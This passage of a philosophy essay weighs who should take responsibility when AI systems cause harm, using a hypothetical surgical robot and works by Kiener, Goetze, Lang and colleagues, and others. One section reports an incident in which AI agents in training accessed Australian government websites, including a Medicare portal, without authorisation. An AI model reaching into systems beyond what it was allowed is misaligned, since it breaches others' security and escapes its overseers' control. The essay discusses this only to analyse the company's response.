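Kiener (2024) later went further, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* that many people are answerable for harm caused by AI whether or not they volunteer. A person is answerable if they caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't require fault. The lorry driver is answerable because all drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents and this driver had an accident. The driver's answer can be as short as saying they did everything possible and still failed. The child's parents are entitled to hear this from the driver even if they already know it.

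Kiener's argument starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's remark that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it requires. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Kiener thinks the driver also has reason to do the next best thing after the accident. Dismissing the death as bad luck would disrespect the family, and the driver can avoid this by answering their questions. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as conclusive proof.

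The beach comparison is inexact because the parent failed to do something, while the driver took every precaution the obligation required. Kiener replies that the driver still failed in one respect, since the precautions did not achieve their aim. That is a much weaker kind of failure, and it is unclear why anyone should owe anything because of it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related objection from Shoemaker, who holds that people are answerable only if they have an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they are doing. When harm is unforeseeable, they have no such opportunity. Kiener replies that they had one earlier, when they could take precautions. The surgeon had that opportunity when choosing the patient and checking the robot, and used it well. The reply therefore explains how the surgeon can have something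 to say about the injury, but it does less to show that the surgeon owes the patient an answer.

If Kiener is right, there are too many responsible people rather than too few. Engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users may all have contributed to a self-driving car's crash, and all had obligations to guard against one. Each is fully answerable, although those who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to respond. There are exceptions, such as an engineer whose backup system would have caused the crash if another fault had not caused it first.

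Kiener thinks this creates a new dilemma, because it is impractical to question everyone and unjust to single out a few people arbitrarily. On this view, taking responsibility gives others permission to single you out. This may satisfy critics who say that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing, because the volunteer was already responsible.

But it leaves volunteers with much less to do. The 2022 argument relied on the premise that nobody would owe the patient an answer without a volunteer. If the surgeon, the developer and the executive all owe one already, the surgeon who comes forward is only offering to answer first. Even that offer may be unnecessary, because if the surgeon owes the patient a full answer, it is hard to see how the patient wrongs the surgeon by asking for it. Baum and colleagues treat the order in which people should answer as a problem of governance, which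 a hospital could perhaps solve with a rule.

Taking responsibility voluntarily still matters for people who are not strictly answerable. Suppose a new executive takes over the hospital a week after the operation. The executive did not contribute to the injury, so is not answerable for it under the 2024 account, and Kiener's earlier involvement condition would probably exclude them too. Yet the patient may well want to hear from whoever now runs the hospital. Enoch's penumbra, which can include things done by one's country, seems to fit this case better.

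### The surgeon at the bedside

On Kiener's original account, the surgeon could take responsibility before the operation, while explaining the risks, or afterwards, at the patient's bedside. Either way, the patient could demand to know why the surgeon recommended the robot, what the surgeon saw, why nobody stopped the cut and whether the robot is still operating on people. The patient could also decide never to see the surgeon again, which would release the surgeon from the obligation. On the 2024 account, the patient could ask these questions even if the surgeon had said nothing, and could also put them to the developer and the original executive.

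The surgeon may be unable to explain why the robot made the cut. Kiener does not think answerability requires a sophisticated report, and Baum and colleagues hold that people are still entitled to an answer when nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its decision. But a patient learns little from hearing only that everyone did their best.

Baum and colleagues suggest how to make a better answer possible, using the example of an AI agent that handles a researcher's correspondence. The researcher sets out the considerations the agent should respect, inspects records of what it did and revises the instructions. People the agent affects need recognised standing to challenge its actions and the resources to do so. They say that a high-risk system that cannot support this kind of oversight should not be deployed until it can.

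The same conditions seem reasonable for the hospital. Before asking surgeons to answer for the robot and apologise for harm it causes, the hospital should give them access to the robot's records and the authority to challenge its plans or take it out of service.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

During internal training and evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the portal contained private information but that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government did not hear about the breaches until almost three months later.

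OpenAI responded publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated September 28. The company accepts causal responsibility, saying that its own models accessed the sites. It also admits it was at fault for not handling its response better, and Smalley and Greig report that this included failing to notify the government promptly. A company that delays telling people about a breach is already responsible for the delay, so it needs no special power to take responsibility for it. OpenAI may also have been at fault for the breach itself, depending on what precautions it took during training, so this may not be a responsibility gap.

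OpenAI makes itself partly answerable in the statement by saying it is sorry and promising to set out what it knows and what it has changed. If Kiener is right about apologies, OpenAI can only apologise for the breach if it is responsible for it, and it would be strictly answerable if it had an obligation to keep its models out of other people's systems, as it surely did. But Kiener's account is meant to give the injured party control over the answer, and for almost three months the Australian government could not demand an explanation because it did not know about the breach.

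OpenAI also says it intends to "take accountability" partly by working with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company will launch an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks. These forward-looking responsibilities do not make OpenAI liable to be punished or to pay compensation, and OpenAI could have accepted them even if another company's models had broken into the portal.

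## Taking responsibility for repair, relationships and future conduct

OpenAI's offer to help Australia prevent future breaches was about what the company would do next. Several philosophers think taking responsibility mostly involves this kind of future action. The surgeon, the developer and the executive cannot undo the paralysis, but they can apologise, help the patient and make the robot safer. A kind stranger could do some of this too, so these philosophers need to explain why the people involved should be the ones to do it.

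### Designers and parents

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compares people who design autonomous systems with parents. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only criticised the child, as someone at the next table might, we would think they had missed something about being a parent. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility, or responsibility for what someone or something else does. Dog owners have it when their dog bites a pedestrian, and employees may have it when their company pollutes a river.

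Goetze thinks that in all these cases it is unclear where one agent's influence ends and another's begins. The parents shaped the child, but the child acted independently. Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement and also uses it to explain agent-regret. Williams's lorry driver is entangled with his own past self, because he wonders what he might have done differently, even though he had no reason to do it at the time. This explanation seems incomplete, since a driver who knew that nothing would have saved the child he hit would probably still feel agent-regret.

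Designers are entangled with their systems in two ways. They choose the training data, write the reward function (the score a system learns to maximise) and decide when training is finished, so their intentions affect what the system does even if it largely programs itself. They also belong to a profession whose members are usually best placed to anticipate harm and correct it.

Entangled people should take on some of the duties a culpable person would have. If an autonomous drone kills a child, its designers should apologise to the family, offer compensation if they can, explain what happened and change the system. They might even give up their military contracts. The robot's developer would also owe the patient more than a software update. Goetze thinks this explains why these duties should fall on computing professionals at all, which professional codes leave unexplained.

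Strong entanglement creates an obligation, and others can demand that the person fulfil it. Weak entanglement gives only a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. According to Goetze, entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, so parents usually have stronger obligations than citizens do. In the hospital case, this oddly implies that a developer whose work is central to their identity would owe the patient more than a colleague who did the same work but thinks of it as just a job. It would be better to measure entanglement by how much a person's choices shaped the robot. On that measure, the developer is strongly entangled, and the executive, who only decided to use the robot, is less so.

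### Dividing the work

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant. An AI with a better record rates it benign with high confidence. The radiologist has perhaps disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies.

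Doctors normally have duties to prevent mistakes, explain their diagnoses, answer for harm and stop it from happening again. But this AI is a black box, so even its programmers cannot explain how it reaches its conclusions. Lang and colleagues think this makes it unclear whether doctors can fulfil these duties, and they identify a separate responsibility gap for each duty. They want the people involved to fill these gaps by voluntarily taking responsibility, and to share it so that nobody has to take all of it.

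| Gap | What someone needs to do | Who should volunteer | In the case of the surgical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anticipatory** | Predict where the AI will fail and prevent harm | Programmers and their companies | The developer looks for kinds of patients the robot may injure |
| **Explanatory** | Explain the AI's conclusions to patients and families | Clinicians and hospitals | The surgeon explains the cut as far as anyone can |
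| **Retrospective accountability** | Answer for harm that has occurred | Clinicians and hospitals | The surgeon apologises and the hospital helps with the patient's costs |
| **Corrective** | Prevent the same error from happening again | Programmers and their companies | The developer uses data from the operation to improve the robot |

Correcting an error can also be a way of making amends. In 2012 a New York hospital sent home a 12-year-old boy who soon died of sepsis. The hospital later introduced a new discharge policy with extra checklists. Lang and colleagues think it owed this change to the boy and his family as well as to future patients.

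Lang and colleagues say that people who refuse to volunteer do something wrong but are not blameworthy. They borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", in which someone must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong but blameless. Refusing is wrong partly because everyone involved knew that the AI was opaque and would sometimes make mistakes, and chose to use it anyway. Lang and colleagues also worry that programmers who refuse will become callous, and that doctors will start to approve whatever the AI recommends.

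It is hard to see why refusing to apologise would be blameless. People who do wrong usually escape blame because they have an excuse, such as ignorance or pressure, and a radiologist with a week to decide whether to apologise may have neither. So if refusing is wrong, apologising looks like an ordinary duty.

Lang and colleagues consider the objection that a doctor could express sympathy without taking responsibility, which might be safer if the family sues. They reply that sympathy alone would ignore the gap, and that a more accurate AI should lead to fewer errors and so less liability overall. The second reply may reassure the profession, but it does not help a doctor who is being sued. They also suggest that people can say "it was my fault" to settle a dispute without believing it. The surgeon should not say this, because the inquiry found no fault and the patient would be right to feel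 misled.

A more basic problem with volunteering to explain or correct a black box is that, if nobody can do it, accepting the duty won't make it possible. Lang and colleagues ask developers only to keep studying the AI's errors and improving it, "even if incrementally". So the volunteer is promising to try to explain or correct the AI, or to find out how.

### Taking responsibility before having control

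In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) argue that it can make sense to accept a duty that one cannot yet fulfil. Following the political philosopher Robert Goodin, they say that forward-looking responsibility for an outcome means making sure that a suitable process is in place, checking on it and stepping in if it stops working. For example, the director of a bus company has to see that it hires qualified drivers and maintains its buses. A director who does this has fulfilled the responsibility even if a storm causes a crash, but one who does nothing and is lucky has not.

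It is fair to assign someone this kind of responsibility only if they already have enough control to ensure the result in normal circumstances, but people can take it on voluntarily with less control. Van de Poel and Sand describe a resident worried about traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot lower the speed limit, so it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for road safety. She can still take responsibility for it and then try to gain the necessary control, perhaps by organising her neighbours or running for the city council. At first she needs only a reasonable belief that she can succeed.

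The reversal does not work for blame, because nobody can gain control over a cut the robot has already made. But van de Poel and Sand think people may owe repair for harm they could not control. Suppose a seizure makes you slap someone and seriously hurt them. You are not to blame, but once you recover you should help them and call a doctor.

The surgeon could promise the patient to make sure the robot never does this to anyone else. The surgeon cannot yet change the software, but could ask for access to the robot's records and the authority to stop it from operating. If the manufacturer and the hospital had already refused, the surgeon could not reasonably expect to gain control and should not make the promise.

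Van de Poel and Sand think that taking on such responsibilities is usually admirable but not required. Sometimes it is a mistake, because new obligations can conflict with old ones. A surgeon who spends every evening investigating the robot may neglect other patients. Taking responsibility can become a duty if the problem is serious or urgent and the person is both connected to it and unusually able to solve it. Having caused the problem is probably not enough by itself to create this duty, but it counts towards it, as does having authority over the area.

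The duty to prevent another injury therefore seems to fall mainly on the developer, who understands how the robot learns, and the executive, who has authority over its use. The executive has part of this duty even without volunteering for it, because someone who can already take the robot out of service can fairly be held responsible for deciding whether to do so. The surgeon's promise goes beyond what the surgeon can now control, so it is closer to being admirable.

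### Correcting the machine

People could also direct some of their response at the robot. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) credits Daniel Tigard with developing a corrective, forward-looking kind of responsibility. But Tigard denies that there is a gap for volunteers to fill, so this is not a defense of volunteering.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises Tigard's argument that there is no responsibility gap. If we can trace the harm to a human, that person is responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. On this view, the surgeon's offer is either unnecessary or a response to a mistaken demand. But volunteering, like promising, can make a previously inappropriate demand appropriate.

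Tigard also thinks that people can adapt their practices of holding others responsible to unusual targets. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) describes these practices as ways of communicating moral demands and improving future behaviour. They usually depend on the target being able to understand and respond. When that ability is missing or unusual, people adjust how they interact, as adults do with small children. Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines. Hospital staff might question the robot through its records, correct its technique or limit it to simpler operations.

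Champagne and Tonkens would call this pretense. Goetze objects that retraining a machine is like retraining a dangerous dog, which is managing it, not holding it responsible. If the aim is to protect the next patient, what we call the retraining may not matter much. But it matters to the patient who is already paralysed, because retraining the robot gives that patient no one to talk to.

Tigard's 2019 work on medical error comes closer to voluntary responsibility. Many reformers want hospitals to move away from blame because frightened staff may hide their mistakes. Tigard argues that individual blame still has a place, since clinicians who accept it are well placed to apologise and to show families that they take the mistake seriously. This argument does not justify accepting blame for the robot's cut, because the surgeon did not make a mistake. But the patient may also need someone to treat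 the injury as serious.

### Relationships and trust

In *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies*, Conradie and Nagel (2025) argue that a person can be justified in taking responsibility even if others would not be justified in holding that person responsible. They ground this justification in the quality of people's relationships and the trustworthiness of the wider system in which they use the technology.

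The conditions for taking responsibility are easier to meet than the conditions for being blamed. One explanation is that the conditions for blame protect people from unfair treatment. If the patient blames the surgeon for something the surgeon could not control, that is unfair to the surgeon, but there is no unfairness when the surgeon freely offers to help. Van de Poel and Sand make a related point when they distinguish what others can reasonably expect of a person from what that person wants to take responsibility for.

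This only removes an objection to volunteering, and the surgeon still needs a reason to volunteer. Conradie and Nagel draw on the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's 2022 lectures, published with commentaries by Calhoun, Björnsson and colleagues. The lectures concern what it means to be a responsible person, which is different from being responsible for a particular outcome. A responsible tenant who sees water coming through the ceiling calls the landlord without first working out who left the tap running.

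The surgeon's relationship with the patient could be the reason to take responsibility. The patient agreed to the operation because the surgeon recommended it. If the surgeon now cites the inquiry's report and leaves the rest to the hospital's lawyers, the patient may reasonably conclude that the surgeon's concern ended with the operation. Taking responsibility shows the patient that the surgeon still cares. A friend of the patient could be just as sympathetic but would not have this reason to take responsibility, because the patient did not rely on the friend's advice about the robot.

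This reason has an advantage over moral entanglement because it does not depend on uncertainty about the surgeon's influence. Even if the inquiry established exactly how much the surgeon, the developer and the robot each contributed to the harm, the surgeon would still have a relationship to repair. The reason may also apply to the executive who takes over after the operation and now represents the hospital in its continuing relationship with the patient.

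Relationships do less to explain why the developer should come forward, since the patient may never have heard of the developer. The wider system matters more, because someone who agrees to robotic surgery relies on engineers, testers and regulators they will never meet. If all of them respond to an injury by saying that they followed procedure, nobody is looking after the system as a whole. The developer can make the system more trustworthy by taking responsibility for finding out what went wrong and changing how the robot learns.

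Being trustworthy is different from being trusted. A moving apology might persuade patients to trust the hospital even if the robot remains just as dangerous. An argument based on trustworthiness therefore supports apologies only if those apologizing also work to reduce the danger.

However, the benefits of taking responsibility may show only that it is useful to act as if one were responsible. A marriage might go more smoothly if one spouse always took the blame for flat tyres, but that would not make the spouse guilty. Kiener's objection to the blank check applies here too, since a better relationship cannot make a faultless person blameworthy. The argument is much more convincing when the surgeon takes on obligations to explain, help and prevent further harm, because people can give themselves such obligations.

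Relationships may also put the most pressure on the wrong people. A junior surgeon who visits the patient every day may have the closest relationship and the least power to change anything. A defender of the relational argument could reply that a good relationship doesn't require one person to take responsibility for every failure in it. The executive and the developer also have their own reasons to act, because they can do things to make the system trustworthy that the junior surgeon cannot. This seems right, but it means that the closeness of a relationship cannot by itself determine who should do what.

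Even if the patient refuses to see the surgeon again, the developer has as much reason as before to correct the robot, because doing so would protect future patients.

### Are some gaps worth keeping?

Danaher argues that it is sometimes better if nobody is responsible. Some choices are tragic because moral demands conflict and every option leaves one of them unmet, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two dying patients. People can pretend that such a choice isn't tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Danaher calls the last response responsibilisation. It can be a heavy burden, and passing the choice to another person only moves it. Passing the choice to a machine could spare everyone this burden, but only if people accept that a responsibility gap will remain.

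Lang and colleagues borrowed Danaher's term for their own proposal but apply it to cases where only the outcome is tragic. Neither the radiologist nor the surgical robot had to choose between conflicting moral demands, and the robot just made a bad cut. Danaher's argument therefore gives the hospital little reason to leave this patient without an answer. It would be more relevant if the hospital used an AI to decide which of two patients gets the last operating slot of the day.

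Even there, the relief would go mainly to the staff. The patient who lost the slot might still want to know why. The executive could explain how the AI ranks patients and take responsibility for reviewing it, and nobody would have to remember choosing between two particular people. That would keep some of the benefit Danaher has in mind. But whoever chose the ranking rule has already made a version of the tragic choice, so using the AI cannot remove the burden completely.

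*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that a responsibility gap, even if it existed, would not necessarily be a problem. Lang and colleagues cite a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller that gaps are tolerable if the technology's benefits are large enough. This argument could justify using a robot that paralyses fewer patients than human surgeons do, but it would not justify ignoring the patients the robot does paralyse.

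### When taking responsibility is cheap

Executives and developers could say they take full responsibility for harm but give up nothing and carry on as before, as some politicians do after a scandal. Goetze worries that computing professionals may accept praise for their systems while avoiding calls to repair the harm those systems cause. *Find the Gap* (2024) gives a reason to expect this, arguing that modern organisations often shield their members from the people their systems harm. The hospital executive, for example, could accept responsibility at a press conference without having to face the patient.

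Even a sincere offer can protect the person who was really at fault. Suppose the inquiry was wrong and the developer had secretly skipped an important test. If the surgeon has already apologised in public, journalists and hospital managers may lose interest in the case.

The best protection against empty acceptance of responsibility is a commitment specific enough for others to check. For example, the executive could promise that the robot will not operate again until an outside engineer has examined its records, and could give the patient the engineer's name and a date for the report. This fits van de Poel and Sand's account, since seeing to something includes checking on it. Lang and colleagues' division of the work also helps, because the patient would know whom to ask about each part.

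There is less risk of shielding someone else if the surgeon takes responsibility for repair without taking the blame. Offering to help the patient does not imply that the surgeon's carelessness caused the injury, or that nobody else's did. The surgeon can say so and promise to support any further investigation. The patient can then get help without waiting months for the result. If the investigators later discover the skipped test, the developer will be to blame, but the surgeon will still have to keep the promises made to the patient.
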